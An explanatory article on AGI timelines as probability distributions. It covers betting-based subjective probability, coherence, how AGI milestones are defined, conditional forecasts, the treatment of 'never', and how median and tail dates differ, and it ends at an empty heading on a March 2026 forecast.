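# AGI timelines as probability distributions, and what short, medium and long timelines mean

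## What it means to have a timeline

A forecaster's timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a probability distribution over the dates when it might arrive, including the possibility that it never does. AGI is AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks about as well as people, though each forecaster defines it a little differently. Hardly anyone who says "I have a two-year timeline" believes that AGI will arrive exactly two years from now. The speaker gives some probability to next year, some to the 2040s, and usually some to never.

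A single figure such as "two years" leaves out most of the speaker's uncertainty. Suppose that at the end of 2026, two people both see a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028. One gives it 95 percent by 2031. The other gives it only 60 percent by 2050, because they think that if today's methods fall short, finding a replacement could take generations. Both can honestly say "two years", but they would plan quite differently for a pension or a research career. A third person might use the same words for the single most likely year, or for some kind of average. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, warns that almost everyone who hears "4 years" will understand something like "between 3 and 5 years", even when the speaker's real range runs to decades.

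The arrival of AGI also has no sharp boundary. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside it, for example by bringing a rope, but once inside they can't say at which step they entered. A forecaster might therefore have trouble naming the year AGI arrived even afterwards, so every date in a timeline is somewhat vague.

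### Probability as degree of belief

The probabilities in an AGI timeline are subjective. Each is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a particular person expects something. An insurer can estimate the chance that a forty-year-old dies within the year by counting earlier forty-year-olds, but AGI arrives once or not at all, so forecasters have no earlier cases to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes subjective probability from physical chance, such as the chance that a radium atom decays, and from the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. Forecasters try to match their probabilities to the evidence, but two careful people can read the same evidence and reach different numbers, and no measurement will settle which of them is right.

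The classic way to measure a probability that describes a state of mind is to look at bets. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed this approach in the 1920s and 1930s. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, imagines someone who is willing to either buy or sell, for 30 lire, a ticket that pays 100 lire if some event occurs. The person's "betting ratio" is then 0.30, and for de Finetti that ratio is the person's probability for the event. The person must be willing to take either side because this removes the temptation to haggle. Similarly, a forecaster has a probability of 55 percent for AGI by the end of 2040 if they would as happily buy as sell, for $55, a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then.

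The betting picture also yields rules for probabilities. De Finetti gives the example of someone who sets betting ratios of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 on a contest ending in a win, a draw or a loss. An opponent can buy all three tickets for 90 lire and collect 100 whatever happens. If the ratios are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent can instead sell all three tickets for 110 lire and pay out 100. Only ratios that add up to 1 prevent a guaranteed loss. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss a Dutch book, and they call probabilities that rule it out coherent. According to the same encyclopedia's entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument goes back to Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. For a timeline, the three results become "AGI by the end of 2040", "AGI later than that" and "never". A forecaster can divide the future into more periods, but the probabilities of AGI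 arriving in each period, plus the probability of "never", must still sum to 1.

Coherence also requires that the probability of AGI arriving *by* a date never fall as the date moves later. Richard Pettigrew's *The Dutch Book Arguments* gives a parallel example about sea levels. Nobody should be more confident of a rise of over two metres in the next century than of a rise of over one metre, since the first cannot happen without the second. Likewise, if AGI arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2040. Suppose a forecaster gives 30 percent for 2030 but 25 percent for 2040. An opponent sells her the 2030 ticket for $30 and buys the 2040 ticket from her for $25, which leaves her $5 down. If AGI arrives by 2030, both tickets pay $100 and cancel out, so she loses $5. If it arrives between 2031 and 2040, she owes the opponent $100 and loses $105 in total. If it arrives later or never, neither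 ticket pays and she loses $5.

Coherence requires little more than that. Someone who gives 90 percent to next year and someone who gives 90 percent to "never" can both be coherent. The rules help people find inconsistencies in their probabilities, but they don't prevent bad judgement. De Finetti compared them to formal logic, which isn't meant to settle whether Socrates is a man or a tree, and which lets us conclude that he is a snake if we assume that he is a tree and that trees are snakes.

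### Why AGI is awkward to bet on

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could not have used the money if he had won. Bets about AGI have a milder form of this problem, and they may also take decades to pay out.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) published the terms of a bet meant to get around this. His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that AI outside human control will destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if such an AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky had to be paid first because he could not collect after the end of the world, but this makes the bet much like a loan. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates stay below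 5.5 percent, the annual rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years.

A little arithmetic shows how badly such a deal measures belief. If Yudkowsky cared about a dollar in 2030 exactly as much as a dollar in 2017, the terms would break even for him at a 50 percent chance of doom. If he discounted later money by 4 percent a year, they would break even at about 17 percent, and at 5.5 percent he could accept them while giving doom no chance at all. An outsider who sees only the terms can't tell these cases apart. (In this instance the outsider would go wrong anyway. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that the bet need not reflect "a strong epistemic stance" on his part. He had lost two large bets in 2016, Caplan kept winning, and he wanted Caplan's record on the side of the world's survival.)

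People's bets on AGI also depend on what they expect money to be worth once AGI exists. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes an expert on a country's politics who is convinced that a candidate will win, but thinks the victory would be so disastrous that she wouldn't care about any money she received after it. She has no reason to bet on the candidate, so anyone who infers her beliefs from her bets will conclude the opposite of what she thinks. Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of the prize depends on the event being bet on.

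The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Let $p$ be a forecaster's real probability that AGI arrives by some date, and let $k$ be the value to her of a dollar in a world with AGI, relative to a dollar in a world without it. She considers a ticket that pays $1 if AGI has arrived, with all payments falling due on that date. At a price $x$ she stands to gain $1-x$ in the AGI world and to lose $x$ in the other, so she is indifferent when $pk(1-x) = (1-p)x$, which gives

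$$x = \frac{pk}{pk + 1 - p}.$$

With $k = 1$, the price equals her probability, as de Finetti wanted. If she gives AGI a 50% chance but thinks money will be worth a tenth as much to her if it arrives ($k = 0.1$), because everyone will be either dead or provided for, she will pay only about 9 cents. If she expects the owners of capital to do far better than everyone else after AGI, $k$ could exceed 1 and her price would overstate her probability. Nobody knows what $k$ is, and people who disagree about when AGI will arrive tend to disagree about $k$ too.

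Betting works even less well for measuring someone's probability that AGI will never arrive. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* acknowledge that a bet cannot reveal someone's probability for a claim that nobody can verify, and a person who bet on "never" could not collect on any date, because AGI might still arrive later.

Some people have bet on developments short of AGI instead. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu challenged people who expected dangerously capable AI within a few years, and two of them accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, years before anyone had to agree on whether AGI existed. Such a bet can be settled quickly, but it measures beliefs about something short of AGI, not about how far that is from AGI itself. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look at interest rates. In standard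 growth models, people who expect to be very rich soon, or dead, have less reason to save, which raises real interest rates. Someone who expects AGI sooner than other investors do can therefore borrow cheaply now or bet that rates will rise, which could pay off as soon as those investors change their minds. But interest rates also depend on many other things, and at best they reveal what investors jointly believe.

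The usual solution is to keep the idea of a fair price but drop the actual bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Howson and Urbach with a version in which a person's degree of belief is the price she *regards* as favouring neither side, whether or not she would ever bet. A forecaster can then imagine a prize that is paid promptly and keeps its value, but she no longer risks money by answering carelessly. She may also find that she has no single price, and would buy the 2040 ticket at $45 but sell only at $65. In that case "55 percent" is more precise than her actual opinion, as is probably true of most numbers in most timelines.

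### Two curves for one opinion

The table below sets out the timeline of an invented forecaster at the end of 2026. Each date means the end of that year.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | Chance added since the row above | Average per year in that stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2030 | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 2040 | 55% | 30% | 3% |
| 2060 | 75% | 20% | 1% |
| 2100 | 90% | 15% | about 0.4% |

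The remaining 10 percent covers everything else. Say that she gives 4 percent to arrival after 2100 and 6 percent to "never".

The second column holds cumulative probabilities. Plotted against the date, they form a curve that rises over time and, as coherence requires, never falls. Hers levels off at 94 percent because she assigns the other 6 percent to "never". The last column is a rough version of the density curve, which shows how much probability falls in each year. Her density is highest in 2029 and 2030, followed by a long tail. The two curves hold the same information, since the density at any moment is the slope of the cumulative curve, and the cumulative probability at any date is the area under the density curve up to that date.

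To find the chance of arrival between two dates, subtract. If $F(t)$ is the cumulative probability at date $t$, then

$$P(\text{arrival after } a \text{ and by } b) = F(b) - F(a).$$

Her probability for the 2030s, meaning after the end of 2030 and by the end of 2040, is 55 − 25 = 30 percent. For the period between the end of 2028 and the end of 2060, it is 75 − 10 = 65 percent. Probabilities for dates between the table's rows have to be estimated. Spreading the 30 percent evenly over the ten years would give 40 percent by the end of 2035, but her own figure would be higher if she thinks the early 2030s are likelier than the late ones, as she may well do.

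Density curves are easy to misread because readers tend to look at the peak. This forecaster's curve peaks in 2029 and 2030, yet she thinks there is a 75% chance that those years will end without AGI. The width of the bars also matters. Those are her two most likely individual years, but if somebody redraws the chart with one bar for each row of the table, the tallest bar is 2031 to 2040. It has twice the probability of the two years before it because it covers ten years. Cumulative curves avoid this problem and make it easier to compare several people on one chart, but they make it harder to see where the probability is concentrated.

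### One person's uncertainty and a group's disagreement

Published timelines often come from groups rather than one person. A wide spread in a group's timeline can mean that each member is unsure, or that the members are fairly sure of different dates.

Imagine a panel of ten people in which everyone gives AGI a 50 percent chance by 2040. They agree completely and have very little idea what will happen. In a second panel, five people say 95 percent and five say 5 percent. Each of them is close to certain, and half of them are in for a surprise. The average is 50 percent in both panels. Statisticians can separate the two components with an identity. If person $i$ gives probability $p_i$ and the average is $\bar p$, then

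$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{average of } (p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the total variance. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty within each person's forecast, averaged over the panel, and the second is the disagreement between people. The total is 0.25 for both panels, but in the first it is all uncertainty, while in the second uncertainty contributes less than 0.05 and disagreement the other 0.20. For a panel split between 15 percent and 85 percent, the two terms would be about equal.

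Real experts seem to be near that even split, at least on questions about AI in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts about AI's progress and effects from 339 people in industry, academia and policy. Uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each made up roughly half of the total variance, so the spread of the experts' best guesses captured only about half of the group's uncertainty.

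The spread of forecasts across a group does not necessarily show how uncertain each member is. Economists faced this problem well before AI forecasters did, because surveys of inflation or interest rates often collect one number per person. Krueger and Nolte (2015) quote a 1987 warning from Zarnowitz and Lambros that whether the spread can be used to measure individual uncertainty is an empirical question, and that the answer "can by no means be taken for granted". People who all read the same reports may give similar dates for AGI even if none of them is very confident in the date.

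The remedy is to ask each person for several probabilities or dates, and then to report the uncertainty within each forecast separately from the disagreement between experts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* illustrates this with two ranges. The first runs between the dates at which the median expert's cumulative probability reaches 20 percent and 80 percent. The second covers the probabilities that the middle half of the experts assigned to a single fixed date. The first range is in years and the second in percentages, so they are hard to confuse.

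## Which event the date refers to

A probability distribution over AGI dates can't be interpreted unless the forecaster says which event it is about. In July 2026, the estimated date on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. These estimates are compatible because they are for different events.

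People who talk about timelines often don't say which event they mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events they might have in mind: an AI system with particular capabilities, some effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, AI taking over AI research, AIs being visibly in charge, and everyone's death. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 without expecting it to kill everyone within their lifetime.

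### The main targets

The table gives the events that forecasters most often use. Small differences in wording can matter a good deal.

| Event | What has to be true | Physical work included? | Limit on cost or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project | No | 5% of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can replace the project's human researchers as well | No | 1% for research, 5% for coding |
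| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Any tenth of remote jobs on half of US AI computing power |
| 99% of remote jobs | AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023 | No | None stated |
| AGI, 2026 expert panel | A system on the market beats the 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | No | At most 5 times the cost of human labour |
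| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| Metaculus's "general AI system" | A single system passes four set tests | Yes, assembling a model car | None stated |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Not specified | None stated |

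The AC, SAR and TED-AI definitions come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AC has arrived when an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for software work. A SAR also needs "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the arrival of a SAR at roughly the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *AI Futures Model* has a more exact test for TED-AI. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the system could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States,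 though not necessarily all at once.

The HLMI wording comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for a much easier milestone, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The two definitions are easy to mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), at one point quotes the older wording when discussing researchers' answers to the newer one.

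The meaning of "transformative AI" has also changed. The definition in the table is Holden Karnofsky's original, from 2016. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often turn it into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. In the Forethought essay, Ord uses the term more loosely, for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A forecaster could easily expect the rate of scientific progress to double many years before economic growth accelerates tenfold.

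The expert panel's definition appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It compares AI with professionals' performance in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. However, a footnote to the same post describes the event as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than the definition's requirement of beating the 90th percentile.

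The Metaculus question has the longest fine print. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, reproduces it in full. The system must:

- reliably hold up for two hours against judges who are trying to unmask it as a machine, in a conversation that can include text, images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions;
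- average 90 percent on a set of questions from many fields of expertise, with at least 75 percent in each;
- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, counting only its top answer to each.

It must also be one integrated system that can, for example, report on its progress while it builds the car. A public demonstration would settle the question, as would a credible statement by the developers that their system can do all this, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author picks.

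### Events that require other events

Some of these events can't happen without others. The AI Futures Project stipulates that a SAR must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so on any date when a SAR exists, an AC exists too. Call the harder event $B$ and the event it requires $A$. The ways for $A$ to have happened by date $t$ divide into those in which $B$ has happened as well and those in which it hasn't, so

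$$F_A(t) = F_B(t) + P(A \text{ has happened by } t \text{ but } B \text{ has not}).$$

The last term is a probability, so it can't be negative, and $F_B(t) \le F_A(t)$ at every date. Because B requires A, B can never have a higher cumulative probability than A, and B's 50 percent date, if it has one, can't come before A's.

The gap between the two curves at a given date is the probability that AI will be able to do all the coding by then but people will still have to choose the experiments. Someone who gives 70 percent to an AC by the end of 2028 and 50 percent to a SAR by the same date is giving 20 percent to that outcome. If the gap is close to zero at every date, the forecaster thinks automated research will follow automated coding almost at once.

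HLMI could do every task, so it could also replace 99 percent of remote jobs, except any in which clients insist on a human. An AI that could replace those jobs would also pass the 95 percent test for TED-AI, provided it didn't need too much computing power. A forecaster who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 should therefore give each of the other two at least about a 50 percent chance by then.

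TED-AI and SAR are harder to put in order. TED-AI does not necessarily include a SAR, even though AI research is a cognitive task, because "virtually all" allows exceptions and the two definitions set different limits on computing power. A system might match the best researchers but cost more than any company could afford. Forecasters generally expect a SAR first because its owners can use it to build better AI. Mowshowitz thinks TED-AI would follow quickly.

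For other pairs, neither event has to come first. An AI that could do every remote job might fail the Metaculus test because it can't build the model car, while a system that passed all four tests might be very bad at running a six-month project. Sarma and colleagues argue that checkable criteria narrow the target and make it easier to reach, which would make prediction-market dates too early. That seems right for the exam questions and the programming problems, but the car requirement makes the target harder to reach and pushes the date later. Because the system must pass every test, the chance that it will exist by a given date can't exceed the chance that the least likely test will be passed by then. A forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance to each of the other three tests by 2030 but 40 percent to the car can give at most 40 percent to all four.

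The rule applies to one person's forecasts made at one time. Forecasts from two different groups can break it without anyone being inconsistent, but it is still odd that AI researchers expect all tasks to be automated about seventy years before all occupations.

### Existence, deployment and effects on society

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability. Societal transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

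Their example is a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right. Suppose a company has a TED-AI at the end of 2029. It might keep the system to itself for legal or strategic reasons, and once it starts selling access, employers would still have to reorganise around it. Limited computing power could also delay the effect on jobs. A system that only just meets the definition of TED-AI needs half of the country's AI computing power to do a tenth of the remote jobs, so using all of it would cover only about a fifth. Replacing the rest would take more chips and electricity, or AI that needs less computing power.

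The fifteen-year gap is uncertain. In American factories, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that such delays will recur, because software spreads much faster than electric motors and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

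AC, SAR, TED-AI and HLMI are all defined by capability. The expert panel's AGI must also be commercially available, and the Metaculus question uses the date when someone first publicly describes the system. If developers kept a TED-AI secret for a year, it would count immediately for the TED-AI forecast but not yet for the other two. Transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, belongs to the last stage. The stages must occur in order only when they concern the same AI. AGI can't change society before it exists, but weaker systems could have a major effect on labour before anyone builds AGI.

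Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to estimate when HLMI would arrive, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes a world war or a devastating pandemic. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

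To remove a condition $C$, the forecaster has to bring back the worlds that it excluded:

$$F(t) = P(C)\,F(t \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,F(t \mid \text{not } C).$$

A forecaster might give a SAR a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 20 percent chance with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30 percent. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 percent. The 50 percent date moves from before the end of 2028 to after it because the unconditional forecast includes the slower scenarios. Mowshowitz likewise says of the November forecasts that the timelines get longer if AI companies or governments limit the pace of development.

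The expert panel's forecast is conditional in a different way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. The median answers were 80 percent and 2050. If a typical expert holds both views, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50 = 40 percent, not the 50 percent that readers may assume. The unconditional probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 62.5 = 50. The panel's conditional figures were 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, and a straight line between them puts that date in the late 2050s.

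Conditions can also make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. Somebody might give a SAR a 60 percent chance by 2028 "with no slowdown" and an Automated Coder a 55 percent chance by 2028 with no condition. A SAR requires an Automated Coder, so it can't be more likely under the same conditions, but the first forecast covers only worlds without a slowdown. In the researchers' survey, only the HLMI question mentioned undisrupted science, and Grace and colleagues name this as one possible reason why the answers about occupations came out so much later.

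Lifland and colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause, which their forecast assumes won't happen. If companies do pause and no SAR arrives in 2027, that won't show the forecast was wrong.

### Is AGI too vague to date?

Because AGI has so many definitions, some commentators conclude that the term is useless. The AI Futures Project comes close to agreeing. They "basically abandon" it in favour of their own milestones, though they keep it as a loose name for the whole group.

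Ord replies with the comparison to hikers, who can plan for the cloud without knowing exactly where it begins. But he accepts that the idea of the cloud helps them far more in the valley than in the haze at its edge, where they could argue about whether they are inside yet. He thinks AI has already reached that haze.

Suppose, for example, that reasonable people could differ by four years about when AGI arrived. That would hardly matter to a forecaster in 2000 whose 80 percent interval ran from 2020 to 2080. But if a forecaster at the end of 2026 expects AGI within two years, disagreement about what counts as AGI could last longer than the wait itself.

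In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that the best current AI should already count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher, but he agrees that the matter is open to debate. This is partly because familiar definitions are loose. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, leaves it unclear which tasks qualify and how many are "most". AI's abilities are also uneven, so both sides of the debate can find evidence for their view. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dan Hendrycks and others that compared AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall, up from 27 percent for GPT-4, but had critical gaps in areas such as long-term memory.

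Narrower definitions leave less room for dispute about whether the event has happened. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues and Mowshowitz, all of whom expect very rapid progress, still described SAR and TED-AI as future events. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was also still open in December, with an estimate of April 2030 from about 1,900 forecasters. But a precise question can fail to measure what people care about. The Metaculus question could stay open for years because no AI has assembled a toy Ferrari, even if AI is doing most office work by then. The expert panel avoids this problem by voting on whether a system meets the definition, but its members must then forecast when the other panelists will agree, as well as how the technology will progress.

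## What the 50 percent and 99 percent dates tell you

Even when a forecaster has settled which event she means, a request for a single date can have several honest answers. The invented forecaster from earlier gives a 90 percent probability that the event happens by the end of 2100, 4 percent that it happens later and 6 percent that it never happens. She could answer 2030, 2039, 2049 or 2100, depending on how she understood the question.

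### Mode, median, mean and percentile dates

Her mode, the single most likely year, is a tie between 2029 and 2030. She gives each a 7.5 percent chance, so if she predicted either one, she would expect a 92.5 percent chance of being wrong.

Her median, or 50 percent date, is the date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Her cumulative probability rises from 25 percent at the end of 2030 to 55 percent at the end of 2040, and a straight line between those points puts her median in spring 2039. Other percentile dates work the same way. Her 10 percent date is the end of 2028 and her 90 percent date is the end of 2100, so her 80 percent interval is 72 years long.

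You can't tell that length from the median alone, just as you couldn't for the two people who shared a median of two years. The interval shows the spread but not how the probability is distributed inside it, and readers can easily forget that she gives a 20 percent chance to an outcome outside it.

The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. If we leave out "never", put the probability in each period at the period's midpoint, and put the 4 percent for dates after 2100 at 2150, her mean is the middle of 2049. If we put the 4 percent at 2500 instead, the mean moves to 2064, but the median does not change.

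The mean comes late because AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive centuries from now. Most timelines therefore rise steeply and have a long tail on the right, and on such a curve the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported both kinds of average for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. The median of the respondents' 50 percent dates was 2040, but the mean was 2081. The form accepted any year up to 5000, so one respondent out of 170 who changed an answer from 2100 to 5000 would have delayed the mean by at least 17 years. (These are averages over people rather than over one person's possible futures, but late dates pull on both in the same way.)

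Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can make the forecast seem to change more than it did. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In a note added that November, they said that 2027 was their modal year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. By January 2026 it was December 2030, and several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its forecast. They were right about the direction, but in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects that they compared the old mode with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median had moved back by about two and a half years, and counting from 2027 instead makes the delay look a year longer. The group admits that it hadn't reported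 its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Some of the articles instead used the date that a computer model gives when every input is set to its median. This can differ a good deal from the median of the model's forecasts. Suppose AGI requires two breakthroughs, and work on the second can't start until the first is made. Each has a constant chance of happening per year of work, with a median wait of five years. Adding the medians gives ten years, but the median of the total wait is about twelve, because a long delay in either stage can outweigh any time saved in the other.

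### When AGI may never arrive

Including the forecaster's 6 percent for "never" breaks the calculation of the mean. To average the possible waits, she has to multiply each one by its probability, and "never" has no length. If she declines to give it one, the mean is undefined. If she treats it as an infinite wait $T$, then

$$E[T] = 0.94 \times (\text{mean wait if AGI arrives}) + 0.06 \times \infty = \infty,$$

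and the answer would be just as infinite if "never" had one chance in a billion. Anyone who reports a mean date for AGI has either ruled out "never" or, more likely, set it aside without mentioning it.

The median still exists because finding it only requires putting the outcomes in order, with "never" after every date.

The effect on percentile dates follows from a short rule. Let $p$ be the probability that AGI arrives at all, and let $G(t)$ be the chance that it arrives by date $t$, given that it arrives at some point. AGI can exist by date $t$ only in the worlds where it arrives, so

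$$F(t) = p\,G(t).$$

The overall probability reaches $q$ when $G(t)$ reaches $q/p$. If $p$ is 0.8, the overall median is the conditional 62.5 percent date, as in the example of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and the overall 10 percent date is the conditional 12.5 percent date. $F$ can never rise above 80 percent, so there is no 90 or 99 percent date, and the 80 percent interval that starts at the 10 percent date has no end date. A median exists only if $p$ is at least 0.5, and a 99 percent date exists only if the probability of "never" is at most 1 percent.

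Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never" instead of naming a year. Two people did so for the 10 percent date, seven for the 50 percent date and 28 for the 90 percent date. By the rule above, those 28, about a sixth of the sample, gave at least a 10 percent chance that machines would never reach the level in question. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. If they left them out of the medians too, their median 90 percent date of 2075 is the middle answer of the 142 people who named a year. Counting the 28 as later than everyone else would move the median to about the 60th percentile of those 142 answers, and so to a later date.

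Medical statisticians use the same formula, which they call a cure model, for patients who may never relapse. A cured patient has an infinite waiting time until relapse. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) object that patients who never relapse eventually die of another cause, and that it is better to ask what happened to them instead. They analyse 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants. Under a cure model, patients over 30 seem slightly more likely to be cured, although the difference is within the range of chance. A separate count of deaths offers another explanation, that more of the older patients died before they could relapse.

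"Never" in an AGI timeline could mean that AGI is impossible, that a war ends the civilisation that would have built it, or that governments ban it permanently. A forecaster who raises her probability of "never" from 6 to 12 percent because she has become more worried about nuclear war hasn't become more sceptical about AI. If she answers a survey in which respondents must assume that science continues undisrupted, most of that 12 percent should disappear.

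It is also very hard to tell "never" from "much later". Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients and followed each for two to three years. The curves levelled off with more than half the patients still free of the event, and the standard tests indicated that a cured group existed, even though nobody was cured. The risk came in waves, and the study had ended during a lull. When they extended the follow-up to six to seven years, the curves levelled off again, at around 25 percent. *survextrap*, an article on software for extrapolating survival curves, adds that exactly the same curve can arise because some people are immune or because everyone faces the same risk, which fades towards zero.

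AGI forecasters have far less data than those statisticians, since they have a single case, in which AGI has not yet arrived. Nothing our forecaster could observe in the next few decades would show whether her last 10 percent should be split into 4 percent for "after 2100" and 6 percent for "never", or 9.5 percent and 0.5 percent. Only the second split gives her a 99 percent date, which falls in some later century.

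### How far off the 99 percent date can be

Even if a forecaster is sure AGI will arrive eventually, her 50 percent date doesn't determine her 99 percent date, which also depends on the shape of her probability distribution.

The simplest shape comes from a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the probability that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If this is always 5 percent, the chance that AGI is still to come is 95 percent after one year and about 90 percent after two. It falls to 50 percent after 13.5 years and to 1 percent after about 90. Whatever the rate, each wait as long as the median halves the chance that AGI is still to come. Six halvings leave 1/64 and seven leave 1/128, so getting down to 1/100 takes between six and seven, or more exactly

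$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 2} \approx 6.6.$$

With a constant hazard, then, the 99 percent date is always 6.6 times as far away as the median.

A constant hazard suits someone who thinks each year is much like the last. Another common choice is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows the familiar bell curve. It suits a forecaster who thinks her estimate could be wrong by some factor, so that a wait of less than half her median seems as likely as one of more than twice her median. If the median wait is $m$ and $\sigma$ (sigma) measures how unsure she is, the date by which the probability reaches $q$ is

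$$t_q = m\,e^{z_q \sigma},$$

where $z_q$ is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve that has a share $q$ of the probability below it. For 90 percent $z_q$ is 1.282, and for 99 percent it is 2.326. The 99 percent date is therefore $e^{2.326\sigma}$ times as far off as the median. That multiple is about 10 when $\sigma$ is 1 and about 33 when $\sigma$ is 1.5.

The table compares four people with a median of ten years. All figures are years from now.

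| Shape of the curve | Mode | 10% date | Median | Mean | 90% date | 99% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 10 | 11 | 19 | 32 |
| Constant hazard | 0 | 1.5 | 10 | 14 | 33 | 66 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 10 | 16 | 36 | 102 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 10 | 31 | 68 | 328 |

All four people can say "ten years", but their 99 percent dates run from the 2050s to the 2350s. The second and third people's 90 percent dates are only three years apart, while their 99 percent dates are 36 years apart.

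Doubt about whether AGI will ever arrive pushes these dates later. If the person in the third row puts a 20 percent chance on "never" and keeps the same curve for when AGI arrives if it does, her median moves from 10 years to about 14. At 40 percent it moves to 26 years, and at 49 percent to almost 80. The median still exists in each case, but at 49 percent it depends on the tail nearly as much as a 99 percent date does.

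In the online discussion *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?*, one participant calls the lognormal "a good first guess" but thinks it gives too little probability to very early and very late dates. One suggested replacement is the log-logistic, a similar curve with heavier tails.

### Kokotajlo's forecast in March 2026

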